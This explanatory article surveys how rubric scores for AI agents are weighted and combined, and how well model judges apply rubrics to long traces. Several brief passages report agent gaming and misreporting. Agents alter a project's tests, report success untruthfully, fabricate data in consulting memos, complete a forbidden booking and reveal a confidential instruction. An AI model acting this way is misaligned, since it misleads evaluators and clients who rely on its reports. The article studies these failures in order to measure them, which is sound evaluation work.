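| Mistral-7B | PointRubric | 99.00% | 86.44% |
| Mistral-7B | RubricHub-6 | 97.24% | 75.71% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | PointRubric | 98.08% | 94.25% |
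| Qwen3.6-27B | RubricHub-6 | 98.26% | 89.90% |

The researchers equalised the gains by using the correct labels to rescale each criterion, so that unsatisfied responses averaged 0 and satisfied ones averaged 1. This removes G, but the share of groups that the judge ranked entirely correctly fell in 10 of 12 settings. The largest fall was from 36.99% to 21.95%, and the share rose by 0.71 points in each of the other two settings.

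Rescaling fails because it also divides the judge's errors by the gain. An error of 3 points is a quarter of a gain of 12, but all of a gain of 3. Unequal gains therefore do some good, since they give less influence to criteria that the judge can't assess clearly. The drawback, as with weights based on steady verdicts, is that influence shifts towards whatever is easy to check.

Limiting extreme scores worked better. For each group of responses, the researchers split the judge's scores into a low and a high cluster, took the median of each, and moved any score outside those two medians to the nearer one. This raised the share of fully correct rankings by 0.48 to 5.13 points over raw scores across all four combinations of judge and dataset. Replacing Mistral-7B with Qwen3.6-27B as the judge raised the share more, by 9.59 points on PointRubric and 22.12 on RubricHub-6.

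In another test, the researchers defined the correct ranking using PointRubric's official weights, which are 3 for "hard" criteria and 1 for "soft" ones. Scoring with these weights instead of equal weights raised accuracy in four of ten settings, lowered it in four and left it unchanged in two, even though they had defined the correct ranking. The changes ranged from −0.96 to +1.73 points. Weights learned from labelled data raised accuracy in nine of the ten settings, by up to 5.19 points. All these experiments rank responses to a single prompt, so they don't show how much unequal gains matter when evaluators average agents' scores over many tasks.

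### Changing the weights in BankerToolBench

*BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026) tested a ranking of agents more directly. The benchmark, developed with 502 current and former bankers, has 100 tasks like those senior investment bankers give to junior ones, such as building a spreadsheet model of a merger or preparing a slide deck for a client. A task takes a banker five hours on average, and the agent has to find data in company filings and other sources before producing the files.

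The judge is an agent that opens the finished files, so it can check whether a spreadsheet cell contains a formula or just a number. The rubric for a task has 150 criteria on average, each with a weight of 1 (nice to have), 3 (minor), 5 (major) or 10 (critical). At least four bankers worked on each task and had to agree on its criteria and weights. They also sorted the criteria into six categories, of which technical correctness has the largest target weight. The judge marks each criterion as pass or fail. A task's score is the weighted percentage of criteria passed, and an agent's score is the average over tasks.

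The researchers tested nine models from 2025 and early 2026. GPT-5.4 scored 58.1, GPT-5.2 scored 56.1, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 53.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 53.2. They then recalculated the ranking under three other sets of weights, and again with the weight of one category tripled at a time. To compare each new ranking with the original, they used Kendall's tau:

τ = (C − D) / (C + D),

where C is the number of pairs of models in the same order in both rankings and D is the number in the opposite order.

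| Change | τ | Models that changed places |
|---|---|---|
| All weights equal | 0.944 | Third and fourth |
| 1/2/4/6 instead of 1/3/5/10 | 1 | None |
| 1/9/25/100 instead of 1/3/5/10 | 1 | None |
| Technical correctness tripled | 1 | None |
| Internal consistency tripled | 1 | None |
| Client readiness, instruction following, transparency or risk tripled (four separate tests) | 0.944 each | Third and fourth |

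Nine models form 36 pairs, so reversing one pair gives a tau of (35 − 1)/36 = 0.944. This is the lowest tau in the table, and it means only that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, which were 0.4 points apart, swapped places.

A short calculation shows why the other models stayed put. Let a category have a share c of the weight in every task. If one model leads another by L points overall and by g points within the category, tripling the category's weight changes the lead to

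(L + 2cg) / (1 + 2c).

With c = 20%, a lead of 0.4 disappears once the trailing model is more than 1 point ahead in the category. GPT-5.4's lead of 2.0 over GPT-5.2 would disappear only if GPT-5.2 were more than 5 points ahead in that category. No model was best in all six categories, but the differences weren't large enough to reverse leads of that size.

Lau and colleagues also ran 500 simulations of judge error. They estimated an error rate for each category and kind of verdict by comparing the judge's verdicts with bankers' verdicts on 1,356 criteria. In each simulation, they changed verdicts at random at those rates and ranked the models again. GPT-5.4 came first and GPT-5.2 second all 500 times. Only positions three to five changed, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 swapped in 6.8% of the simulations.

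This is less reassuring than it looks because the simulations treat errors as independent. With about 15,000 verdicts per model, independent errors nearly cancel out, but errors that consistently favour one model's style would not.

The judge's error rates also give a rough estimate of the reward gain in each category. For technical correctness, the judge passed 96.4% of the criteria that the bankers considered met and 13.2% of those they considered unmet, a gain of 0.83. For instruction following, it passed 93.5% and 39.6%, a gain of 0.54. Meeting a critical criterion worth 10 points therefore adds about 8.3 expected points for technical correctness but only 5.4 for instruction following.

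Weights also tend to have small effects in experiments on pairs of responses. As the previous section described, accuracy changed little when Qian and colleagues combined the same verdicts in different ways, and pairwise weights brought only modest gains.

### A leaderboard with many possible leaders

Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, found a less reassuring result for the Open LLM Leaderboard v2, an older public ranking of 4,576 models. It averages scores from six benchmarks, which correspond to the dimensions of a rubric. The researchers drew 10,000 random sets of weights and checked whether the model that led under equal weights still came first.

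They drew the weights from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces positive numbers that add up to 1. Its setting α controls how close they stay to equality. For K benchmarks, the standard deviation of each weight is

√[(1/K)(1 − 1/K) / (Kα + 1)].

| α | Average weight | Standard deviation of each weight | Trials with a different leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16.7% | 4.8 points | 12% |
| 5 | 16.7% | 6.7 points | 19% |
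| 1 | 16.7% | 14.1 points | 38% |
| 0.1 | 16.7% | 29.5 points | 63% |

At α = 1, where every possible set of weights is equally likely, 23 models came first at least once. The bottom row is an extreme test, because one benchmark often gets most of the weight. The top row is harder to dismiss, because few designers could justify choosing a weight of 17% over 12% or 22%.

The leader under equal weights ranked 441st on MATH, the mathematics benchmark. It led because it did well on the other five benchmarks, so weights that favoured mathematics could easily displace it. The benchmarks also overlap. BBH, which tests reasoning, and MMLU-Pro, which tests knowledge across subjects, have a rank correlation of 0.96, so equal weights count nearly the same information twice.

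Two rankings can have a high tau and still differ in the way that leaderboard readers care about most. When Sha and Zhao removed MMLU-Pro, the new ranking had a tau of 0.946 with the old one, almost the same as the lowest value in BankerToolBench. But 4,576 models form about 10.5 million pairs, so this tau means that about 280,000 pairs changed order, ignoring ties. The leader fell to fourth and 1,477 models moved by more than 100 places, although nine of the top ten stayed in the top ten.

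The choice of benchmarks affected the ranking more than their weights did. Of the possible sets of four benchmarks from the six, the best reproduced the full ranking with a tau of 0.943 and the worst with a tau of 0.764. This suggests that a rubric designer should choose the dimensions before spending much time on their weights.

### Few dimensions, weak correlations and close scores

The two benchmarks differ in ways that help explain their results. BankerToolBench averages thousands of criteria for nine models, most with well-separated scores, while the leaderboard averages six scores for thousands of models, many with nearly equal totals.

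The effect of the number of dimensions and their correlation can be calculated in a simple case. Suppose that K dimensions have the same spread and that every pair has the same correlation r. Let the weights wᵢ add up to 1. The correlation between the total with these weights and the total with equal weights is then

√{[(1 − r)/K + r] / [(1 − r) Σ wᵢ² + r]}.

The table applies this to a rubric that gives 40% of the weight to a fifth of its items. With five dimensions, one gets 40% and the other four get 15% each. With 100 criteria, 20 get 2% each and the other 80 get 0.75% each.

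| Correlation between items | 5 dimensions | 100 criteria |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.894 | 0.894 |
| 0.2 | 0.949 | 0.995 |
| 0.5 | 0.980 | 0.999 |
| 0.8 | 0.994 | 1.000 |

If the criteria are uncorrelated, adding more of them doesn't make their weights matter less. But if they are even slightly correlated, the weights of 100 criteria hardly matter, because what the criteria have in common dominates the total. Real criteria come in clusters, such as formatting and accuracy, and a designer who reweights a whole cluster is in effect reweighting one of a few broad dimensions. Tripling a category's weight is therefore a harder test of how stable the scores are than changing the weights of scattered criteria.

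Negative correlations limit what any average can represent. For two standardised dimensions with correlation ρ, Sha and Zhao prove that the best possible compromise correlates with each of them at

√[(1 + ρ)/2].

With equal weights, the average of two standardized scores correlates equally with each. That correlation is 0.99 when the correlation between the two scores (ρ) is 0.96, 0.71 when ρ is 0, and 0.42 when ρ is −0.64. The last value of ρ comes from MATH and the reasoning benchmark MuSR in a selection of 188 well-known models. An average of those two scores resembles neither closely, and giving one more weight weakens the average's correlation with the other.

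Across all 4,576 models, the same two benchmarks have a correlation of about 0.5, largely because bigger models tend to do better on both. An evaluator comparing a few strong agents therefore can't rely on correlations from a broad population. The leaderboard's benchmarks also agreed less among its strongest models than among those in the upper middle of the ranking, which helps explain why the top place was so sensitive.

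For any two agents, the shape of their scores determines whether a change of weights can reverse their order. Let dᵢ be agent A's lead over agent B on dimension i, so that A's overall lead is Σ wᵢdᵢ. Moving an amount of weight δ from dimension i to dimension j changes that lead by

δ(dⱼ − dᵢ).

If one agent scores higher than another on every dimension, no set of weights can reverse their ranking. Under equal weights, the hypothetical agent from the first section, with scores of 8, 6, 7, 5 and 9, ties with an agent that scores 7 throughout. Moving 5 percentage points of weight from tool use, where it scores 9, to decisions, where it scores 5, lowers its total by 0.05 × 4 = 0.2 and puts the steadier agent ahead.

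The best two models in the Tongji study scored 7.63 and 7.62. Moving 5 percentage points of weight from one dimension to another would erase that gap if the leader's advantage were 0.2 points larger on the first dimension than on the second. The best and worst models were 0.39 points apart, so moving a dimension's entire 20% weight to another would reverse their order only if the best model's advantage were more than 1.95 points larger on the first dimension than on the second.

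### The argument for equal weights

The case for equal weights in the previous section also has mathematical support. In *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, Wainer (1976) considers predicting an outcome from k measures, all standardised to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. He assumes the best coefficients are uniformly distributed between 0.25 and 0.75, and replaces them all with 0.5.

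If the measures are uncorrelated, an error of γ in one coefficient lowers the explained share of the outcome's variance by γ². The average of γ² over that range is 0.5²/12 = 1/48, so the expected loss is k/48. (Wainer's paper has k/96 because the integral in the proof leaves out the density of the uniform distribution.) With three measures, the best coefficients explain about 81% of the variance on average, and equal ones explain about 75%. This loss is noticeable but modest for someone who knows nothing about the right weights.

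When weights have to be estimated from data, equal weights can even predict better than fitted ones. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes describes a study that used test scores, undergraduate grades and college selectivity to predict later faculty ratings of 111 psychology graduate students. Weights fitted to part of the data gave predictions that correlated at 0.38 with the faculty ratings of other students. Equal weights on the standardised measures gave a correlation of 0.48. The admissions committee's own ratings correlated at 0.19, though only 23 students had usable committee ratings.

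Dawes reports that fitted weights need 15 to 20 cases per measure before they predict new cases better than equal weights do. The five Tongji dimensions would therefore need 75 to 100 traces, each with an independent human rating. A rubric with 150 criteria would need 2,250 to 3,000, more than most projects could collect.

The argument holds only under certain conditions, most of which Wainer states explicitly. A higher score on each measure must always be better or always be worse, and it must be known which. The measures should correlate positively. Their best coefficients must be roughly similar in size, so Wainer advises dropping measures with very little influence.

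The measures must also be standardised, and in most rubrics they aren't. Equal stated weights on raw scores can give one dimension 80% of the effective weight, as in the tool use example. Wainer's result supports adding scores with equal spreads, which in that example would require very unequal stated weights on the raw scores.

The argument is more limited for composite indicators, which combine measures of health, education or income into one score for a country. These often have no later outcome to predict, so the weights reflect a judgment about what matters, and regression cannot show which judgment is right. Dawes recommends simple weights here too, as long as experts know which measures are relevant and whether each should raise or lower the score. But the leaderboard's results show that a different set of defensible weights can change the winner. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite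 Indicators* (OECD and European Commission, 2008) advises designers to test how much a ranking depends on choices such as the weights.

How much this matters depends on how the score is used. In the table above, two totals based on five moderately correlated dimensions had a correlation of 0.98. That is close enough for separating strong agents from weak ones, but it may not be for choosing which of two nearly equal agents to deploy.

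## Averages, minimum requirements and serious failures

An average lets an agent make up for a weakness at a fixed rate of exchange. Under the Tongji weights, an agent with 10 on four dimensions and 0 on tool use averages 8.0, the bottom of "Excellent", although a 0 means that its tool use was chaotic or missing. Scores of 10, 10, 10, 5 and 0 average 7.0, and so do five 7s. More generally, a loss of d points on dimension i disappears from the total if dimension j rises by

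d × wᵢ / wⱼ,

which is one point for one when the weights are equal.

Decision theorists call such rules compensatory. Under a non-compensatory rule, a poor score on a critical dimension limits the result, however high the other scores are. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) applies this distinction to AI and warns that a simple average across abilities can overstate general competence when one basic ability is missing.

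The Tongji agent depends on its tools. When Zhang and colleagues removed the spatial navigation tool, the quality score of the finished days fell by 75.1%, to 1.85 out of 10. The separate rubric for reasoning deducts only 2 points for a complete failure of tool use, plus any points lost under information gathering where it overlaps with tool use.

### The share of the score kept after one failure

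Aich and colleagues measure how cheaply an agent can fail something essential. They suppose that a response meets every criterion except one that most of their simulated panel calls essential, and calculate the share of the score it keeps. If several criteria are essential, the measure uses the one that costs least to fail. When all weights are positive and add up to 1, the share is

R = 1 − min wᵢ,

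where the minimum covers the essential criteria only. With five equal weights, R is 80%.

Across 60 rubrics written by experts, R averaged 95.0%. A rubric with 20 equally weighted criteria has the same value, so the average partly reflects how many criteria the rubrics contain. It also reflects which criteria carry the most weight. When the researchers moved weight to inessential criteria, R rose from 95.6% to 97.4%, then 98.8% and finally 99.6%. R is calculated from the weights alone and does not account for any gates a rubric may have.

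If several dimensions are essential, reweighting can't make a failure on any one of them lower the score sharply. With five dimensions, the smallest weight is at most 20%, so an agent that fails only that dimension and gets full marks on the rest still has an R of at least 80%. For any one essential failure to halve a perfect score, each essential dimension would need at least half the total weight, which is possible for at most two dimensions. A designer who wants this for three or more has to change the rule that combines the scores.

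### Other rules for the same scores

The table applies six rules to four sets of scores. Tool use is the last score in each set, and the fourth set belongs to the uneven agent from the first section. The gate, the cap and the penalty apply when tool use scores below 4, where the "Fair" band starts.

| Rule | 10, 10, 10, 10, 0 | 10, 10, 10, 5, 0 | 7, 7, 7, 7, 7 | 8, 6, 7, 5, 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
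| Average | 8.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Gate: the total becomes 0 | 0 | 0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Cap: the total can't exceed 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Lowest score | 0 | 0 | 7.0 | 5.0 |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 0 | 7.0 | 6.9 |
| Penalty of 3 points | 5.0 | 4.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |

Every rule except the average ranks the steady agent above both agents that can't use tools. Only the average and the penalty distinguish between those two agents.

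### Gates and caps

A gate is appropriate when a failure makes the rest of the work worthless. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), a benchmark of long professional tasks, includes a task in which the agent writes instructions for a machine tool. If the simulated tool collides with something or gouges the part, the run scores 0, however close the finished shape is to the reference. Otherwise, the share of the surface within 0.3 mm of the reference counts for 70% of the score, and the share within 2 mm counts for 30%.

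Gates can also stop an agent from earning points for doing nothing. In some tasks in *Anchor* (2026), the agent has to repair a broken plan while changing as little as possible. An agent that changed nothing would otherwise earn partial credit for keeping changes small, so the benchmark gives 0 to any run that leaves the broken plan in place.

*KWBench* (Maloo, 2026) provides evidence that averages can reward polished work on the wrong problem. The prompts for its 223 professional tasks don't state what the difficulty is. In one task, the model has to plan how to manage an employee's poor performance and notice that the employee is a protected whistleblower. A response that fails any mandatory criterion scores 0. The best of 16 models, Claude Opus 4.6, met every mandatory criterion on 27.9% of tasks. Responses that scored 0 still met about half of the remaining criteria, so an average would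 have given them credit. Among responses that met every mandatory criterion, quality was about 83% for all the models, so the models differed mainly in how often they recognised the problem.

The disadvantage is that most responses then tie at 0, whether they nearly passed or missed the point entirely. Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, try to avoid this by combining three rules in a benchmark of 100 programming tasks. A run's score is

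- 0 if it fails a gate, for example by altering the project's own tests;
- min(Σ wᵢcᵢ, κ) if it passes the gates but fails a "blocker", an essential property of the change;
- Σ wᵢcᵢ otherwise.

Here cᵢ is the score on criterion i, from 0 to 1, and κ is a cap such as 0.60. With that cap, a run that fails a blocker gets 0.60 if it would have earned 0.85, but keeps its score if it would have earned 0.40. Four of the seven models tested earned full marks on only 1.0% to 3.8% of their runs, so a pass/fail score would hardly have separated them. With partial credit, these four scored between 32.2% and 40.0%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash was clearly ahead of the other three.

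A cap often doesn't change a run's score, because runs that trigger one tend to have other faults. In *AgentSWE* (2026), where coding agents build other agents, 33 of 113 graded runs triggered at least one cap, but a cap determined the final score in only 15 of those.

*PPT-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of slide-editing tasks, softens the gate with a formula. It contrasts this with the rule in Mind2Web 2, a benchmark of web-search agents, where one critical criterion at 0 makes the whole group 0. If all critical criteria pass, the group's score is the average of the others. *PPT-Eval* instead uses

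s = max{0, c − 0.3(1 − n)},

where c is the average of the critical criteria and n the average of the rest. If an agent meets three of four critical criteria and half of the others, it gets 0.75 − 0.15 = 0.60 instead of 0. But this brings compensation back among the critical criteria, since failing one of the four costs only a quarter of a point.

Another compromise is to group several criteria into one item that counts only if all of them hold. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), which studies rubrics as training rewards, describes this approach. A group could combine "looked up the museum's hours" and "scheduled the visit within them". An agent that looked up the hours but ignored them would then earn nothing for that item, although it could still make up the loss on other items.

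All gates magnify a judge's errors near the threshold. Suppose an agent scores 10 on four dimensions and the judge hesitates between 3 and 4 for tool use. The average is either 8.6 or 8.8, but with the gate from the table, the total is either 0 or 8.8. Capping the total at 5 instead reduces the jump but doesn't remove it.

Using several gates also makes a sound run more likely to fail. If each of five gates wrongly fails 5% of sound runs, and the errors are independent, only about 77% (0.95⁵) of sound runs pass all five. Gates are therefore safer for requirements that a program can check. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, criteria scored by a language model carry only 0.85% of the benchmark's total weight.

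The requirement also has to be essential. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) sorts the gates in *Agents' Last Exam* into critical gates, which protect the result; process gates, which protect a required method; and administrative gates, which protect the packaging. An administrative gate might reject a correct result because the file lacks a required field. The researchers found no such cases in the runs of five agents, because the values in every candidate file were also wrong. Rerunning the benchmark's own grader did change one or two recorded failures per agent to passes, and between two and nine recorded passes to failures.

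### The lowest score and the geometric mean

Using the lowest score as the overall score treats every dimension as essential. It also assumes that a 5 for tool use is as bad as a 5 for logic, which the Tongji descriptions don't establish. Higher scores on other dimensions don't raise the result, so scores of 10, 10, 10, 10 and 5 rank no higher than five 5s.

Using the lowest score as the total also biases it downwards when scores are noisy, because the lowest score is usually one the judge set too low. If an agent deserves 7 on all five dimensions and the judge's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the lowest score will average about 5.8. With 15 dimensions it would average about 5.3, so adding dimensions lowers the total even if the agent is equally good at all of them.

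*Willful Disobedience* limits the rule to critical checks. Its software scores a trace as the weighted average of all checks or the lowest critical score, whichever is lower. A check of the predicted final state normally has low priority, but it becomes critical if the agent does something it should have refused, such as completing a forbidden booking. If tool use were the only critical dimension in the table, the first two agents would get 0 and the other two would keep their 7.0.

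The geometric mean is a compromise between the average and the lowest score. With equal weights on five dimensions, it is

G = (x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅)^(1/5).

Halving any one score multiplies G by 0.87, whether the score falls from 10 to 5 or from 4 to 2. The rule therefore requires that ratios between scores be meaningful and that 0 be a true zero, whereas an ordinary average requires only equal steps between scores.

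The geometric mean, G, is too sensitive to scores near zero. With 10 on the other four dimensions, raising tool use from 0 to 1 lifts G from 0 to 6.3, but raising it from 1 to 2 adds only 0.9. Scores of 0 and 1 both lie in the "Poor" band, whose description doesn't help a judge choose between them. Replacing zeros with a small positive number doesn't solve the problem, because G then depends heavily on the number chosen. A floor of 0.1 gives the agent without tools 4.0, while a floor of 0.00000001, the value in *AdaRubric*, gives it 0.16.

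The floor does no harm in *AdaRubric*, where scores start at 1. The software can combine the scores of an agent's steps using the geometric mean or the lowest score. If nine steps score 5 and one scores 1, the ordinary average is 4.6, the geometric mean is 4.3 and the lowest score is 1. Using the lowest score makes sense if the bad step was an unauthorised payment, but makes little sense if it was a clumsy search that the agent soon corrected.

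### Negative points

An agent can offset a penalty for a fault by scoring higher on other criteria. *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation* (2026) gives an example with graded scores. Two positive criteria, weighted 10 and 5 and scored 4 and 2, contribute 50 units. An undesirable property with a weight of −10 and a score of 3 subtracts 30, which leaves 20. Three more points on the first criterion would add 30 and cancel the penalty.

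Deducting points is reasonable for faults such as padding, which make a report worse without making it useless. It is a poor way to handle fabricated data, because the designer would have to know in advance how many points a response might earn elsewhere to set a large enough penalty. If the rubric also raises negative totals to 0, further faults don't lower the score of a response already at 0, so training doesn't discourage them.

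*DeliverBench* (2026), a benchmark of multi-stage professional projects, separates ordinary faults from fatal failures. Ordinary criteria have weights from 1 to 10, positive or negative. Fatal failures have a weight of zero because the benchmark checks them separately, so no number of points can offset them.

### Reporting the scores separately

An evaluator can also publish the scores on each dimension without combining them. Sediqin and colleagues do this with four checks on recorded benchmark results: whether the grader gives the same result again, whether the agent computed its answer, whether it reported its success truthfully, and whether five repeated runs stay in the same score band. Claude Opus 5's most common failure was on the first check (8 of its 20 recorded passes), and GPT-5.6 Sol's was on the second (12 of 18). These failures need different fixes, and an average would hide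 which check each model failed most.

The researchers also report that only 19 of 84 recorded passes (22.6%) cleared all four checks. Requiring all four is strict, but readers can see which check caused each failure.

Separate scores don't always produce a ranking. If one agent is better at logic and another at using tools, readers must decide which matters more, and they may not state the weights they use. An average is useful for comparing agents if it is reported with the share of runs that had a serious failure, so for most purposes I would include both.

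### A consulting benchmark with strict and relaxed scores

Asthana, Saksena and Sahu (2026), in *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work*, applied several of these rules to the same responses. Their benchmark has 70 tasks written by management consulting experts. The responses came from OpenAI's o3-deep-research, the deep research version of Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Claude Opus 4.6 with web search.

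Many tasks contain traps in which one wrong number reverses the recommendation. In one task, a client must choose between a fixed shipping contract for $9.9 million and the spot market, where prices vary. A policy file contains an outdated fuel price of $400 per ton, which makes the spot market look cheaper at $8.19 million. The same file requires the agent to look up the current price. At the current price of $620 per ton, the spot market costs $9.97 million and the fixed contract is the better choice. A memo that uses the wrong fuel price could be well organised and still give the client bad advice.

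Each response first went through yes/no checks, 14.9 per task on average. A former consultant then scored it from 0 to 3 on data integrity, analytical rigour, relevance and focus, execution precision, and format, and a second expert reviewed the scores. Let V be the percentage of checks passed and r̄ the average of the five expert scores. The relaxed score, from 0 to 100, is

S₀ = 0.5V + 0.5 × 100r̄/3.

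The strict score is S₀ if all five expert scores are above 0, and 0 otherwise. Separately, a response counts as good enough to use if no expert score is 0, r̄ is at least 2.5 and V is at least 80%.

| | o3 | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average expert score (0–3) | 1.89 | 1.68 | 1.55 |
| Checks passed | 60.2% | 58.2% | 48.6% |
| Relaxed score | 61.5 | 57.2 | 50.2 |
| Strict score | 61.4 | 52.6 | 38.5 |
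| Responses with at least one 0 | 10.0% | 30.0% | 41.4% |
| Responses accepted | 15.7% | 12.9% | 12.9% |

The strict rule doubled o3's lead over Claude, from 11.3 points to 22.9. This was the only difference in strict scores that remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Claude's score fell the most under the strict rule because 29 of its 70 responses received a zero. Most often the zero was for data integrity, where it means the response fabricated or seriously misstated data.

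o3 lost almost nothing, but its failures were not mild. Its 35 zeros came from only seven responses, so each of those scored 0 on all five criteria. They had almost no points left for the strict rule to remove. Claude's 62 zeros were spread over 29 responses, which would have averaged about 28 points under the relaxed rule. The strict score therefore penalises partial failures heavily and adds little to the penalty for total ones.

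The acceptance rates correspond to 11, 9 and 9 responses, too few to distinguish the agents. On 45 of the tasks, no agent produced an acceptable response. The three agents performed about equally well for a client who would use only accepted reports, but the frequency of zeros matters more to someone who might act on an unchecked report.

The ban on zeros never affected acceptance, because all 57 responses with a zero also failed one of the other two conditions. Asthana and colleagues keep the ban as a safeguard against future cases, but it can never be the only reason a response is rejected. Even a response with one 0 and four 3s averages 2.4, which is below the 2.5 minimum.

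A demanding threshold on an average always implies some minimum for each score. If K equally weighted scores can be at most M and must average at least T, then none can be lower than

KT − (K − 1)M.

With a threshold of 8, the Tongji rubric requires a score of at least 5 × 8 − 4 × 10 = 0 on every dimension, so the agent without tools just reaches the threshold. A threshold of 9 would require at least 5 on every dimension.

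Changing the weights had much less effect than the strict rule. The researchers reduced the share of the yes/no checks from 50% to 40%, 35% and 25%, and also tried weights based on how well each component predicted acceptance. No strict score moved by more than 1.3 points, while the ban on zeros lowered Claude's by 11.7. According to the paper's main text, the order Claude, Gemini, o3 stayed the same under every reweighting, but this contradicts the paper's headline results. In the appendix figures, o3 is first, Gemini second and Claude third each time.

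The average correlation between the five expert criteria was about 0.60, ranging from 0.45 for data integrity and format to 0.74 for data integrity and execution precision. The researchers suggest that the rubric measures two or three underlying qualities. Some of the correlation may also come from a halo effect, because the same expert scored all five criteria.

When criteria are positively correlated, fewer responses score very high on some and very low on others, but high scores can still offset an unacceptable one. Of the 59 responses that passed at least 80% of their checks, 12 had exactly one expert score below 2, the minimum for acceptable work. That score was for execution precision in five responses, data integrity in four and format in three.

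The overall scores also average over large differences between kinds of task. On 13 tasks that required working out unstated intermediate quantities, Claude had the best strict score, 65.0, while Gemini scored 19.5. On 18 tasks with a strict output format, Gemini scored 68.0 and Claude 12.8. The samples are small, but a firm choosing an agent for one kind of work would learn more from these figures than from the overall scores.

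### Two code-optimisation benchmarks

Combining results across tasks raises the same problem as combining dimensions. Qian and colleagues found little benefit in changing how verdicts on criteria add up to a score, but two code optimisation benchmarks show that the rule for combining results can matter a great deal. In both, agents try to make existing software run faster, and the benchmark compares their changes with an expert's.

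Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) examined the benchmarks in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* The first, GSO, has 102 tasks and counts a task as a success only if the agent's code is correct and at least as fast as the expert's. The second, SWE-fficiency, has 498 tasks and gives credit for smaller improvements. It divides the agent's speedup by the expert's to get a ratio qᵢ for each task, then takes the harmonic mean:

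H = N / Σ (1 / max(qᵢ, 0.001)).

Low values reduce the harmonic mean even more than they reduce the geometric mean. An agent that matched the expert on all 498 tasks would score 1. If it fell to the floor of 0.001 on one task, that task would add 1,000 to the denominator and the score would drop to 498 / (497 + 1,000) = 0.33.

Eight agents appear on both leaderboards, which gives 28 pairs to compare. The researchers kept the agents' results fixed and changed only the scoring.

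| Scoring | Rank correlation between the benchmarks | Pairs in opposite order |
|---|---|---|
| Each benchmark's own rule | 0.452 | 9 |
| GSO's pass rule for both | 0.762 | 6 |
| SWE-fficiency's harmonic mean for both | 0.238 | 11 |

The benchmarks agreed more closely when both used the pass rule, but less closely when both used the harmonic mean, so sharing a rule doesn't always increase agreement. The harmonic mean probably reduced it because it depends on a few very bad results, which may come from different agents on different sets of tasks. The correlations are rough estimates because they are based on only eight agents.

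For each of the eight agents, its ten worst tasks out of the 498 in SWE-fficiency made up between 58.5% and 82.8% of the denominator. For Claude Opus 4.5, which still ranked first, a single task made up 33.6%. Raising the floor to 0.5, so that no task could add more than 2 to the denominator, changed the rank of six of the eight agents. Claude Opus 4.5 fell from first to third and GPT-5 from second to fifth.

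The researchers don't propose 0.5 as the correct floor. A heavy penalty may suit users who can't tolerate a single severe slowdown, while others may care more about typical performance. They recommend that evaluators publish how much each task contributes to the score, so readers can tell whether an agent ranks low because of many mediocre results or a few very bad ones.

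## How accurately judges apply a rubric to long agent traces

In the museum example, a rubric might require the agent to look up the opening hours before it schedules the visit. The judge has to find the relevant passages in the trace, compare them with the criterion and give a verdict. A mistake at any of these steps affects the total score by the criterion's full weight.

In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) measured how accurately judges check yes/no criteria against research reports and the traces of coding agents. They used their own benchmark, RuVerBench, and also read the explanations judges gave for their wrong verdicts.

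### Where a judgment goes wrong

The evidence for a criterion may be a single line in a trace of up to 180 turns, or spread over the whole trace. Requirements that apply throughout are hard to check because one exception breaks them. In one case, the agent had to merge similar software tests into tests that run with different inputs. GPT-5.4 found some merged tests and passed the work, although other repetitive tests remained. In another case, a report had to stay within 2019–2023. Gemini 3.1 Pro relied on the period stated in the report, missed older evidence in the text, and passed the report.

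A judge can also find the right passage but mistake a description of an action for the action itself. *OmniStepBench* (2026), an agent benchmark, uses a second model to re-examine positive scores that trigger fixed warning rules. This check found 143 scores that the evidence didn't support. Often the judge had counted plausible text, such as text that resembled a tool call, as completed work. The most common pattern was an agent stuck in a loop. Because the check covers only flagged positive scores, 143 is a count of known errors and gives little indication of the overall error rate.

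Judges in RuVerBench make two main kinds of error when they compare the evidence with the criterion. The first is treating a partly met criterion as fully met. One criterion required a table row to include a study's title, a statistical test and industry diversification, but Qwen3.5-27B accepted a row that gave the study's market, period and conclusion instead. The second is adding requirements that aren't in the criterion. Claude Opus 4.7 failed a report that correctly described a filter for copied code because the report didn't explicitly call the filter a necessary safeguard.

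Sometimes the judge applies a different rule from the one in the rubric. One criterion required output in Chinese, but DeepSeek V4 Pro passed English output because the user had written in English. In another case, an agent rightly refused to reveal a secret key but disclosed the confidential instruction behind its refusal. The judge passed the agent on a criterion about keeping such instructions private, reasoning that it had protected the key.

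### Results on RuVerBench

RuVerBench has 2,458 cases, each with one criterion and a human label. The judge reads a research report in 1,615 cases and a coding trace in the other 843. The reports average about 7,100 tokens and the coding traces about 49,400. The Tongji traces, at about 8,000 tokens, are closer in length to the reports.

Peng and colleagues took the criteria from existing human-written rubrics and removed about 6% as ambiguous or impossible to verify. Two groups of people then independently labelled every case. They agreed on 90.4% of cases, and the researchers settled the rest by rechecking the evidence.

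Ordinary accuracy would be misleading here, because the agents satisfied 698 of the 843 coding criteria. A judge that always answered yes would be right 83% of the time. The researchers therefore used balanced accuracy, averaged over four categories of criteria in each domain:

B = (1/K) Σ ½(Rₖ⁺ + Rₖ⁻), with K = 4.

Here Rₖ⁺ is the share of satisfied criteria in category k that the judge passes, and Rₖ⁻ is the share of unsatisfied criteria that it fails. The judge that always answers yes scores ½(1 + 0), or 50%. The table shows eight of the 18 judges tested.

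| Judge | Research reports | Coding traces | Tool-use criteria in coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.7 | 86.5 | 90.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4 | 89.4 | 89.7 |
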